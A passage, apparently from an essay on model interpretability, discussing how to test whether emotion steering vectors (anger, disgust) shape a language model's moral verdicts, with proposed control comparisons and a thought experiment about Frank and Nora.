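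Xu and Sun (2026) found such an overlap in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They made one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Adding either vector raised or lowered a model's scores for both theories together. The two vectors shared most of their direction, which apparently represented a general request to apply some moral theory. Testing only the Kantian vector, and only on Kantian answers, would have wrongly suggested that its effect was specific to Kantian ethics.

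A test of the input condition therefore needs comparisons. Researchers could add vectors for sadness and fear, to see whether any unpleasant state makes the verdict harsher, and vectors for moral concepts, to see whether these have the same effect as anger. They should also check whose anger a vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other party's. When they added the vector for the other party's anger, Claude apologised. If that vector changed a verdict, the change might only reflect a more placating response.

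The input condition also concerns anger or disgust *at* something, not a general mood. The experiment on preferences suggests how to test for this. In it, the researchers added a vector only while the model was reading about certain activities. If they added the "disgusted" vector only on the words for a fresh peach, and the model then called the peach disgusting but not the bread next to it, the state would at least be directed at the right object.

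Even then, the model might be using its state as evidence of what people call disgusting, which is how Frank uses his disgust. Researchers could test this by telling the model that its reactions have stopped matching other people's. If Frank were told this, he would no longer have any reason to call the milk disgusting. Nora might wonder whether she had a cold, but if the milk still disgusted her and she found nothing wrong with her nose, she could think that everyone else was mistaken.
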